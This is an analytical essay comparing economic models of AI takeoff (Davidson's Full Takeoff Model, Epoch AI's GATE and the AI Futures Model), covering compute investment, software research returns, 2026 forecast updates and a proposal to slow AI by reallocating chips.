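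His rates give a rough breakdown of the growth in effective compute before AI contributes anything. Just after wake-up, the largest training run's share of the world's chips grows by 75% a year, chip spending by 22%, computation per dollar by 25% and software efficiency by 31%. These rates add up to 153% a year, which, compounded continuously, multiplies effective compute by 4.6 each year. Almost half of the growth comes from concentrating existing chips in one training run, and about a seventh from spending on new ones. Once the run's share reaches its limit, the total falls to 78% a year. Software then accounts for 40% of the growth, better chips for 32% and more chips for 28%.

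(The summary says that the run's share triples every year and also gives its growth rate as 72%, but 72% is only a doubling. The lower rate fits the overall speed that Davidson reports.)

On those assumptions, a simple calculation gives about 8 years to cross the gap. The Full Takeoff Model, which includes more obstacles, gives 12 years without AI's contribution and 5 years with it. This comparison removes AI's help with software, hardware and economic output together, so it shows that AI's help matters a lot but not how much of the effect comes through money.

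The better-known median takeoff of about three years comes from a different calculation, in which Davidson ran the model 10,000 times with varying inputs and rejected combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy. This tended to rule out large gaps when the requirements for full automation were low, and reduced the median gap from 10,000-fold to about 2,000-fold. The smaller gap shortened the typical takeoff to about 4 years, and allowing for the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work shortened it to 2.9. In 80% of the runs that reached full automation by 2100, takeoff lasted between 0.8 and 12.5 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies an online version of the model, gives a median of 3.6 years.

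The same runs show what was growing as full automation approached.

| Years before full automation | Computation per dollar doubles every | Software efficiency doubles every | World output doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

Two years before full automation, software and hardware each account for about 40% of the combined growth in the three quantities, and world output, which sets the size of the chip budget, accounts for 20%. A year later the split is about 51% software, 34% hardware and 15% output. These shares are rough because they come from adding up separate medians. The investment loop contributes the least throughout, and Davidson thinks the model still exaggerates its contribution by assuming that firms deploy AI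 as soon as it exists. In practice, the extra output and the spending it pays for would come later.

These results depend heavily on hardware, the part I would trust least if the takeoff is short. The model includes a delay between chip research and the production of better chips. But value for money that doubles in under four months is hard to reconcile with Forethought's view that manufacturers need many months just to fit a new technology into their plants.

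Davidson also tested which inputs most affect the length of takeoff. The training requirements for full automation mattered most, followed by the size of the gap, how badly research suffers when more people or AIs work in parallel, and the returns to software research. None of the seven inputs on his list is a growth rate for investment. Faster spending also brings full automation forward by less than AI's own contribution does. Comparing his dates with those in Ajeya Cotra's earlier "biological anchors" report, Davidson attributed about six years of the difference to help from AI and two to faster growth in training budgets.

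His own final view has the same median of 3 years but a wider range, from 0.3 years at the 10th percentile to 20 years at the 90th. He gives more weight to a sudden jump in capabilities, and also to delays in deploying AI and moving staff to new work.

### GATE's equations for money and chips

Davidson lists the lack of investment incentives among his model's weaknesses, since no one in it decides whether another chip is worth buying. GATE uses his idea of a gap in effective compute and adds a decision-maker. The equations below follow Epoch AI's paper, with some symbols simplified.

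Let Q be the world's stock of compute, in operations per year, and H the operations per year that a dollar of hardware provides. If the world adds hardware worth I dollars at ordinary prices each year, the stock changes by:

change in Q per year = I × H − 0.3 × Q

The second term is depreciation. Epoch AI uses a rate of around 30% a year, because chips fail and become obsolete. Just keeping the stock of compute constant therefore costs money. If nobody bought chips for a year, the stock would shrink by about a quarter, although software progress at the recent pace would more than make up for the loss.

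Buying quickly costs extra. The total bill for adding hardware worth I is:

cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × I × H ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

Here a sets how soon the extra costs appear and χ how steeply they rise. Epoch AI considers values of χ above 2, partly because a chip factory takes 1.6 to 2.2 years to build. For illustration, if χ = 3 and a = 1 year, adding 30% to the stock in a year, which only replaces what wears out, costs 1.3 times the ordinary price. Adding 100% costs 2.3 times the ordinary price and adding 300% costs 7 times, with the last chip in that 300% order costing 16 times. Most of a sudden surge in spending would then go to the extra costs caused by delays and bottlenecks, which is how GATE represents a shortage of factories.

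Hardware and software improve through research spending. For hardware:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × (research spending)^λ × (distance left to the limit)

The equation for software efficiency, S, has the same form. If φ is positive, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and if λ is below 1, doubling the budget less than doubles the pace of progress. φ is the inverse of the returns figure in Davidson's model, so his 5.2 for hardware corresponds to a φ of about 0.19, and his 1.25 for software to 0.8. The last term starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the physical limit. If chips can improve a millionfold in total and have improved a thousandfold so far, they are halfway to the limit on a logarithmic scale, and progress runs at half the speed it otherwise would.

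These equations measure research by the money spent on it, whether people or AI do the work. AI adds to output, and higher output can pay for more research, but AI can't speed research up directly. Epoch AI argues that this measure is flexible enough to cover both human and automated research. But it leaves GATE without a separate software loop like the one in AI 2027, in which a company's AI makes its researchers 25 or 250 times faster without a larger budget. GATE would miss most of such a takeoff unless the user manually raised the returns to research spending.

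### From compute to automation and output

The planner splits effective compute between training better AI and running the AI that exists. The share of tasks AI can do then depends on the largest training run, C:

share automated = f + (1 − f) × log(C ÷ C₀) ÷ log(T ÷ C₀)

Here f is the share of tasks already automated at the start, C₀ is the training compute at which automation begins to rise, and T is the training compute needed to automate everything. If T is 10,000 times C₀, each tenfold increase in training compute automates another quarter of the tasks that weren't automated at the start. Letting AI think for longer can make up for less training. In one of Epoch AI's examples, a training run of 10^30 FLOP can match one of 10^31 FLOP if the AI may use 100 times as much computation on each task.

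The compute left for running AI determines the number of "digital workers", each equivalent to one human worker on a particular task. They and people together produce output:

output = A × (combined labour)^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

K is ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines. F is anything in fixed supply, such as land. A is the general level of technology, which Epoch AI holds constant, so AI raises output only by supplying labour. Combined labour adds up the work on every task, but in a way that makes the scarcest tasks count most:

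combined labour = [average over tasks of (people + digital workers)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

Suppose ρ is −0.5, AI can do half of all tasks, and there are unlimited digital workers for them. If the people who did those tasks all move to the other half, combined labour rises eightfold, the same upper limit as in Davidson's model. It can't rise further until AI learns new tasks, however many chips the world buys. Investment in chips can therefore raise combined labour in two ways. Running more AI adds digital workers to tasks AI can already do, with diminishing returns. Training bigger models lets AI do new tasks, which raises the limit.

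Once AI can do every task, the bottleneck disappears. People can then build labour as they build machines, so a larger economy can keep reinvesting without running short of workers. Growth stays high until land, energy or other fixed resources limit it. GATE also caps computation because computers give off heat, but the cap of 2 × 10^38 operations a year, equivalent to about seven quadrillion H100s, is far too high to affect a takeoff.

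### A planner who spends in advance

Epoch AI solves GATE by asking what a benevolent planner would do to make the world's consumption as valuable as possible over all future time. The planner maximises:

sum over all future years of e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) ÷ (1 − η)

where c is consumption per person, g is population growth, β is how much the planner discounts the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Each year, consumption plus investment in chips, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital can't exceed world output.

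In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how much compute it will take to automate each task. The planner buys a chip if the consumption it will eventually make possible is worth more than the consumption people give up to pay for it, so spending doesn't wait for AI to earn anything. If AI will be able to do most jobs in five years, the planner starts spending now, because adding compute gradually is much cheaper than adding it all at the end. The planner weighs these savings against depreciation and falling chip prices, which favor waiting because a chip bought too early will be worn out or outdated when the best AI arrives.

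The planner can spend as much of the world's output on AI as seems worthwhile, regardless of AI's revenue, and doesn't have to persuade lenders or satisfy shareholders who want profits next year. A real company has to convince lenders or shareholders even if it is sure its AI will be worth trillions. The planner's path is therefore better read as what the world could afford if everyone knew how AI would turn out and acted together.

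Epoch AI recognises that this may be too optimistic. It offers GATE as an online sandbox where users can change the inputs, choose low, middle or high estimates, and switch on extra frictions. GATE has no single takeoff time to compare with Davidson's three years. Three of the sandbox's options affect investment.

Under the investor uncertainty option, the planner considers several possible futures. In one of them AI goes on to automate everything, and in the others it gets stuck at, say, 40% or 70% of tasks. The planner invests later and more cautiously than it would with perfect foresight, because much of the money might be wasted. It can rule out a future in which AI gets stuck only once the largest training run has passed the point where that would have happened, and it then revises its plan. But AI always ends up automating everything, so the planner can only err by being too pessimistic.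 The option can therefore show how doubt delays a takeoff, but not a boom in which investors pay for enormous numbers of chips and AI then automates less than they expected.

Another option corrects for research that benefits people who didn't pay for it. The planner in the basic version counts all of those benefits, whereas a company would count only what it can sell. Epoch AI warns that counting them all could substantially bias the results upwards. The option makes the planner act as if research paid off less than it does, which lowers research spending and slows progress in both hardware and software. The planner never revises this assumption, even when research turns out better than it expected. The correction applies only to research, so spending on chips can still be as far-sighted as before.

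The last option stops workers from changing tasks. In the basic version, anyone whose task AI takes over moves straight to another. With the option on, they leave the workforce, so fewer people are left to do the tasks that hold output back. In the example above, combined labour could rise at most fourfold instead of eightfold. At 90% automation, the limit is 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold. Yet Epoch AI reports that this assumption typically affects the path of growth only modestly. One likely reason is that these limits matter only when digital workers are extremely plentiful, and by then AI is close to taking over the remaining tasks as well.

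### Which rule is closer to how people invest?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviewed GATE and thought it improved on earlier models, including Davidson's, in how it represents AI revenue being invested in more chip factories. This was his impression after about three hours with the paper, some of which he skimmed or skipped. It seems right about spending, since GATE explains why each purchase is made and makes buying faster more expensive. Davidson's model is better on research because it includes AI doing the research.

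| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| What sets spending on chips | A preset rate that rises once AI could automate 6% of tasks | A planner weighing future consumption against present consumption |
| Can spending anticipate AI's success? | Only through the wake-up | Yes, from the start |
| Effect of higher world output | Raises chip spending in proportion | Gives the planner more to invest |
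| What slows expansion | A fixed growth rate and limits as a share of output | Costs that rise with the speed of expansion |
| AI's help with research | Direct, as AI takes over research tasks | Through research spending only |

If it became clear today that AI would be able to do half of all office work three years from now, chip spending would rise at once in GATE. In Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, it would not respond until AI could automate 6% of tasks. If AI had passed that mark and turned out to be much less profitable than expected, GATE's planner would cut chip spending. In the Full Takeoff Model, spending would keep growing at about 22% a year even if AI added nothing to economic growth.

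Real investors are somewhere in between. They pay for chips well before the revenue arrives, as they did in 2025 and 2026, but they can lose confidence and they don't control the world's output. A model in which companies spend only what AI has already earned would probably give slower compute growth than GATE in the early years. Neither model can be used to estimate how much slower, because neither includes an AI company's earnings.

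The difference between the two rules matters less in a short takeoff, because under either one, money that arrives after the takeoff has begun takes time to become compute. GATE makes it expensive to shorten this delay, and the Full Takeoff Model caps the growth of chip production however much buyers offer. Spending in anticipation of AI has a bigger effect before the takeoff, when it determines how many chips are in place at the start.

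### Different starting and finishing lines

Davidson's three-year takeoff and AI 2027's one-year takeoff differ mostly because the two forecasts measure different things. Including money and hardware doesn't explain Davidson's longer takeoff, since extra feedback loops can only speed a model up, other things being equal.

Coding is a small part of the economy's work, so AI 2027's superhuman coder might arrive before or after Davidson's 20% mark, depending on what else AI could do by then. Davidson's model stops when AI matches human professionals, while AI 2027 continues to superintelligence.

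Davidson says that he mostly studied the run-up to full automation, but he judges that afterwards AI would probably go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them in less than a year. His main reason, like Kokotajlo and Lifland's, is faster software research. By then AI would have increased the effort going into that research more than tenfold, and he thinks the first doubling of software efficiency would take a month or less. An additional reason is that he expects compute to be growing very fast, because AI would have been improving chip design for years. AI 2027's forecast is similar for the nearest equivalent stretch, from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, which takes about half a year at the medians.

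GATE is even less suited to the later stage. Its automation equation caps the share of automated tasks at 100%, and training a bigger model after that adds no new abilities. More compute means more digital workers, but each still counts as some number of human workers doing a task that humans already do. GATE can therefore represent a trillion AI workers but not a single AI that is much better than any human at choosing which experiments to run. AI 2027's multipliers of 250 and 2,000 depend mostly on that kind of skill.

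## What changed when AI 2027's authors let computing power grow?

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, replaced its earlier forecasts with the AI Futures Model. Compute now grows during the takeoff, but along a preset path, so AI revenue still doesn't pay for additional compute. Other things being equal, more compute makes a takeoff faster, but with Lifland's settings the median takeoff was slower than in AI 2027 because he and his colleagues also changed how they modeled AI's improvement at research.

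### Two uses for the same chips

The new model uses the same formulas for the whole period. In it, AI first learns to do all of a company's coding, then matches the research taste of the best human researcher, and then improves itself without human help. The December version estimates when the first milestone, the automated coder, will arrive using measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a human. The forecasters choose the horizon an automated coder would need and calculate how much effective compute reaching it would take.

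A larger training run directly raises effective compute, and more chips let a company run more experiments, which speeds up its software research. That research also depends on coding labour, from people and AI, and on research taste. AI Futures Project reports that in most simulations, software accounts for more than half of the progress towards AI that can do almost everything.

The forecasters estimate that experiment compute is growing about threefold a year and human staff twofold, and they expect these rates to fall to about twofold and 1.5-fold by 2030. They estimate that ten times as much experiment compute would raise research effort about 2.5-fold, while a hundred times as much coding labour would only double it. If those estimates hold for smaller changes, tripling experiment compute raises research effort by about 55% and doubling coding staff raises it by 11%, so growth in research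 effort comes mostly from compute until AI does much of the work.

The forecasters made these projections assuming that nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AI that can do almost everything), but the model uses them in simulations where somebody does. The projected slowdown in compute growth is a reasonable guess if AI disappoints, but it doesn't account for AI's success, which would be the most obvious reason to build more chip factories.

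### Why the automated coder arrives later

Counting experiment compute pushed back the forecast for coding automation. With Lifland's median settings, the new model forecasts a superhuman coder in December 2031, while the closest comparable version of the old timelines model gave January 2027. The AI Futures Project divides the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Delay |
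|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years |
| Compute and human staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
| Software research needs experiment compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| Other changes, mostly to the time-horizon trend | 1 year |

The old timelines model treated labour as the only input to software progress. Automating coding therefore sped up progress a great deal in that model, since a company can run as many AI coders as it has chips for. Once experiments are also an input, extra coders add less to progress unless the company has more chips to test their work.

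The first row of the table includes an error the forecasters found in their earlier work. In the old model, they implicitly assumed that software progress doesn't get harder, so AI that doubled the pace of research would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency. In the new model, ideas become harder to find as software improves, so a constant speedup gradually loses its effect.

### Fewer extreme takeoffs

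Again with Lifland's settings, the new model gives a 38% probability that takeoff from superhuman coder to superintelligence is as fast as AI 2027's median. It also gives less probability to very fast and very slow takeoffs, which AI Futures Project attributes to growth in the compute supply.

Compute growth is a good explanation for why the new model lacks the old forecast's slow takeoffs. In the old forecast, software research that stalled could remain stalled past 2100. AI's self-improvement also stalls in some of the new model's simulations, but more chips become available each year, so superintelligence can still follow.

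AI Futures Project attributes the drop in very fast takeoffs to a new method of estimating whether AI can keep accelerating its own research. New chips can't explain that drop.

In the old forecast, this depended on r, the returns to software research. Suppose AI does all the research on fixed compute. Each doubling of its research speed takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but the AI also works twice as fast. So the length of each doubling, relative to the last, is:

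2^(1/r) ÷ 2

AI Futures Project gives r in the old forecast as 2.77 and 1.56 at different points. With those values, each doubling takes 64% to 78% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. The two values match the forecast's last two steps; its central case for the first step implied a value of about 4.

The new model focuses on research taste instead. AI with better taste chooses more useful experiments, and their results lead to AI with still better taste. The strength of this loop depends on how much more a top researcher gets from an experiment than a median researcher does, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute grows, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If only taste improves, each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the last in the median case. This corresponds to an r of about 0.8 in the old formula.

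| | Old takeoff forecast | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Compute during takeoff | Fixed | Grows along a preset path |
| Length of each doubling relative to the last, without new chips | About 0.7 | 1.2 from research taste alone |
| Chance of a takeoff as fast as the old median | 50% | 38% |

If the first doubling takes three months, five doublings take about eight months at the old ratio. At the new ratio they take 22 months, unless new chips or better coding speed them up.

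Most of this change comes from the estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. Lifland and his colleagues based it on how fast AI had passed through the human range on a variety of other measures. That's better than no data, though research taste may not improve at the same pace as other skills.

The forecasters added chips, which speeds up the takeoff, but they also weakened the research loop, which slows it down. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of compute growth. Weakening the research loop evidently had the larger effect on the median.

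Only 17% of the simulations have a taste loop as strong as the one in AI 2027, yet 38% of takeoffs are as fast as AI 2027's median, so something other than taste must be speeding up some of them. AI Futures Project looked into this briefly and thought compute growth was the main factor, but automated coding also helps, and AI's speedup at each milestone differs between the two models. Isolating the effect of compute would require running the new model twice and changing only the compute path.

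In the model, earlier takeoffs tend to be faster. Among simulations in which the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35% have a taste loop stronger than AI 2027's, about twice the share among all simulations. Kokotajlo isn't sure that earlier takeoffs would be faster. Part of him expects a late takeoff to be extremely fast, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then. Their first automated researchers might also use that compute so inefficiently that many easy improvements would remain.

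### Adding the missing loops by hand

Lifland and Kokotajlo don't take the model's output as their final forecast. With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 43% chance of getting from an automated coder to superintelligence within three years, which he raised to 60%. He raised the chance of doing it within one year much less, from 26% to 30%.

His main reason for the larger change was that the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research, chip production and the wider economy. These effects take longer to appear than gains from software research, but he thinks they might make a substantial difference within a year. He expects them to matter most when the taste loop is too weak to accelerate by itself. He also thinks companies with abundant AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

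The adjustment raises the probability of a takeoff shorter than three years from 43% to 60%, which brings the median below three years. Lifland's headline view of takeoff speed therefore depends on feedbacks that his model doesn't simulate and whose size he estimated by judgement. He also expected unknown mistakes in the model to point towards a slower takeoff, but thought the reasons for a faster one were stronger.

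Brendan Halstead, another of the model's developers, published his own correction in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). He wrote that accounting for automated hardware research, or any unprecedented speedup in chip production, would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely". He measures takeoff from an automated coder to AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

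To correct for the missing hardware loops, Halstead gave each simulation a maximum takeoff length, drawn with equal probability from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He shortened any longer takeoff to that maximum. An eight-year takeoff therefore had a one in four chance of being cut to two years, a one in four chance of being cut to five, and an even chance of staying at eight.

This rule halves the probability of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the probability of one longer than ten years by three-quarters. A 40% chance of more than five years in the simulations, for example, would become 20%. The correction is milder than Halstead's words suggest, unless very long takeoffs were already rare. It is also crude because the limits don't depend on how capable the AI is, how much money it earns or how many chip factories exist.

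He made one adjustment in the opposite direction, giving a 25% probability to a minimum of six months. The minimum allows for steps in AI research that the model leaves out and that companies have to do one after another.

### Training takes time

In the December version, a better algorithm improved AI without waiting for a new training run, which made very fast takeoffs too easy. The August version simulates the training run of the leading AI, so the company has to train AI with its new methods before it benefits from them. Lifland and colleagues found that this change made the takeoff somewhat slower and reduced the chance of a very fast one.

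The change makes the compute supply more important, because a company with fewer chips takes longer to complete the same training run. It also lets the forecasters estimate how much a policy that restricts compute would slow AI down. Forethought estimates that training a new model takes about three months, a delay that would hardly affect a five-year takeoff but would be a large part of a six-month one.

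Lifland also revised his estimates of research taste in August, this time towards a faster takeoff. Because of a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, he estimated that AI's taste improves about a tenth faster than he had previously thought. He also raised his estimate of the best researchers' advantage over the median from 3.7 times to 4 times.

The forecasters had not updated the projections for compute and staff since December, although Halstead had become more optimistic about AI companies' capital spending in the meantime. News about spending changes the model's compute projections only when somebody edits the inputs.

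### Revenue as a measure of capability

The August update introduced two new ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, because it's unclear what time horizon such an AI would need. The forecasters' preferred method uses the speedup that AI gives a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that AI doubled the engineers' speed in August 2026, that the gain above normal speed would double every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. On those estimates, the gain has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

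The other method uses revenue, in these steps:

1. Relate the leading AI developer's yearly revenue to the capability of its AI. Revenue has so far risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score across many benchmarks.
2. Guess how much the leading developer would be earning when it first had an automated coder.
3. Work out the capability score that goes with that revenue.
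4. Use the model to estimate when AI will reach the score, given the projected growth of compute and AI's help with research.

The index was rising by about 15 points a year in August, so the historical relationship implies that revenue would grow tenfold a year. The revenue of the AI company Anthropic had grown about that fast for several years. Lifland and colleagues expected growth to slow soon and used median rates of five- to sevenfold a year. For example, if an automated coder corresponded to ten times current revenue, it would be a year away at tenfold annual growth and about 17 months away at fivefold.

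This calculation uses revenue only as evidence about AI. Faster revenue growth would lead the forecasters to expect an automated coder sooner, but it would not pay for more chips in the model. A forecast can therefore use revenue and still leave out the investment loop.

Revenue is also an imperfect measure of capability because it depends on profit margins and on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers. The forecasters allow for this only through their choice of numbers. If a company moved half its research chips to serving customers, its revenue would probably rise and its research would slow down. It would then seem to be getting closer to an automated coder if judged by revenue alone.

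In December the forecasters had also considered a simpler extrapolation of revenue, outside the model. They put the combined annual revenue of frontier AI companies at about $20 billion, growing 4.1-fold a year. At that pace it would reach $100 trillion, around the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Kokotajlo gave this extrapolation some weight, though less than he gave the model. It doesn't account for whether enough chips could be built to serve that much demand.

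Kokotajlo got about the same date for the automated coder from time horizons, engineers' speedup and revenue, which made him a little more confident. In July, the AI Futures Project had also raised its estimate of the pace of AI progress from about 65% of AI 2027's pace to roughly 75%.

### The November 2026 forecast

In a report published on 5 November 2026, METR estimated that AI development at Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, with 1.3 to 3 times plausible. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster, which would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, the chance of so large a speedup by then had been less than 4%.

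A 1.7-fold speedup in overall progress requires much more than a 1.7-fold rise in what each employee gets done. Overall progress comes partly from growing compute, which AI doesn't accelerate in this model. If compute growth normally provides half of all progress, software research has to go 2.4 times as fast to produce the speedup.

In response, Lifland and colleagues revised their forecasts before changing their model. They kept the existing settings, discarded the simulations that didn't match the 1.7-fold speedup, and compared the rest with several simpler extrapolations. The table gives each method's predicted date for a superhuman AI researcher.

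| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup of software research per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

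The update's forecasters all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo still gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. This milestone is easier to reach than the one with the same name in AI 2027. The AI has to replace a company's researchers and match the best of them, but it doesn't have to work 30 times faster in 30 times as many copies.

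Compute growth has little effect on the earliest of these dates. At threefold growth a year, a company would have only about a third more chips in February 2027 than in November 2026. An AI researcher that arrived so soon would depend almost entirely on software and on chips companies had already bought.

I would give the February date the least weight. The speedup was unlikely under the model, so the simulations that match it are unusual, and the forecasters reached no firm conclusion about why the model had been wrong. When they also required the simulations to show a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

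The METR estimate is also hard to check. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up research there but said it was hard to tell by how much.

Other commentators were more cautious. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputed the trend itself, arguing that internal data from OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than in benchmarks. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend would imply.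 Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which had released less detail, so his finding and the faster trend could both be true, but of different companies.

### Slowing AI by moving chips

A week after the new forecast, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a proposal for slowing AI development. Under the proposal, AI companies would disclose how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check the figures. Companies would then move chips from research that makes AI more capable to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

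In their example, a company starts with 64% of its compute on this research, plus 2% on customers' requests that it later uses in training. Cutting this combined share from 66% to 15% reduces research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute triples every year, its research compute returns to the old level after about 16 months and then follows its original path with that delay. The cut would not hold back staff and existing AI systems in the same way, so a one-year delay to the intelligence explosion seems plausible.

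The cap limits research's share of compute, so research still gets 15% of any compute the company adds. The chips taken away from research can also earn money. In an illustration where the research share falls to 20%, the share serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. If the company spent the extra revenue on more chips, its research compute would recover sooner and the delay would be shorter.

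## Can AI research speed up without more chips for experiments?

Larsen and Dean's proposal would slow AI by taking chips away from research, which depends on researchers being unable to make up for the missing chips. The sceptics who argue that a shortage of chips holds back software also assume this. If AI multiplies the researchers but not the chips, most of the new researchers may have to wait to test their ideas.

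AI labour could become extremely plentiful. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens per run of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by this figure gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that AI as good as an expert researcher would cost no more to run than current models.

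Automated researchers would have few chips each for experiments. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has about 1 million H100-equivalents for experiments in early 2027, so a million automated researchers would get only about one each. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments already used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs used only 10%. Experiments here are defined broadly as any training that didn't directly shape a released model.

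### When labour can replace compute

Economists often describe a trade-off like this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

research effort = [γ × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

L is research labour, C is experiment compute, and both start at 1. γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a cost-minimising company will use about σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and extra labour can raise research output only up to a limit.

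Suppose AI increases research labour 1,000-fold, compute stays fixed and γ is one half. If σ is 2, the inputs substitute easily:

(0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266

If σ is 0.5, they are strong complements:

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2

So the same increase in labour makes research 266 times as productive in one case and only twice as productive in the other.

| σ | Research effort with 1,000 times the labour | Research effort with unlimited labour |
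|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 times | No limit |
| 1 | 32 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 10 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* finds that with a σ of 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That ceiling is above AI 2027's multipliers of 5 and 25 but below its 250 and 2,000. Showing that labour and compute are complements therefore doesn't rule out a fast takeoff, which also depends on how high the ceiling is.

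A one-time speedup differs from progress that keeps accelerating. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out when acceleration can continue on fixed compute. Rearranged slightly, their equation for software efficiency, S, is:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(−β) × (research effort)^λ

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. Once AI does the research, labour grows at the same rate as S, because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

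If σ is above 1, progress accelerates when λ is greater than β. If σ is exactly 1, only labour's share of the gains counts, so (1 − γ) × λ must be greater than β. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off, and progress can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find a negative β fairly implausible, since a fixed number of human researchers could then set off an intelligence explosion without AI.

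### One set of data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ using data from 2014 to 2024 on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, of staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and the compute used in training. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

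The first estimate of σ is 2.58, which means labour and compute substitute easily for each other. The second estimate replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments about as large as training its best model. The result is −0.10, which is below the formula's minimum of zero but statistically indistinguishable from it. If σ were zero, adding labour would not help without more experiments.

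The estimates diverge because the price of a computation fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. Suppose a computation becomes half as expensive, the largest training run grows tenfold, wages stay the same, and a company spends a larger share of its research budget on compute. If compute is measured in computations, the company has shifted its spending towards the input that got cheaper, which suggests that compute and researchers are good substitutes. If compute is measured in frontier experiments, the company has shifted its spending towards an input that became five times as expensive, which suggests that they are poor substitutes.

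Whitfill and Wu point out a problem with the first version. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate, but it changed it completely. However, the second version has worse data. They had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of frontier experiments never changed, so they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong.

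The first estimate also depends on how the price of compute is calculated, and it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu used a different method. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but by their own conditions a σ below 1 rules out lasting acceleration unless ideas get easier to find. The standard error is 0.1, so the true value could still be just above 1. Even with σ at 0.89, and γ at one half, the ceiling on research effort would be about 300 times the starting level, which would hardly slow the early part of a takeoff.

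The evidence had not improved much by autumn 2026. Cunningham and colleagues call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive and cite no other estimate. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on compute as mixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI replaces human researchers but leaves experiment compute to future work.

### What researchers expect

Another approach is to ask researchers how much they depend on compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland drew on two informal polls. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times as much compute would make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers polled on Slack gave a median answer of 1.18 times. The Slack group also thought that losing 90% of their compute would slow them to 60% of their current speed.

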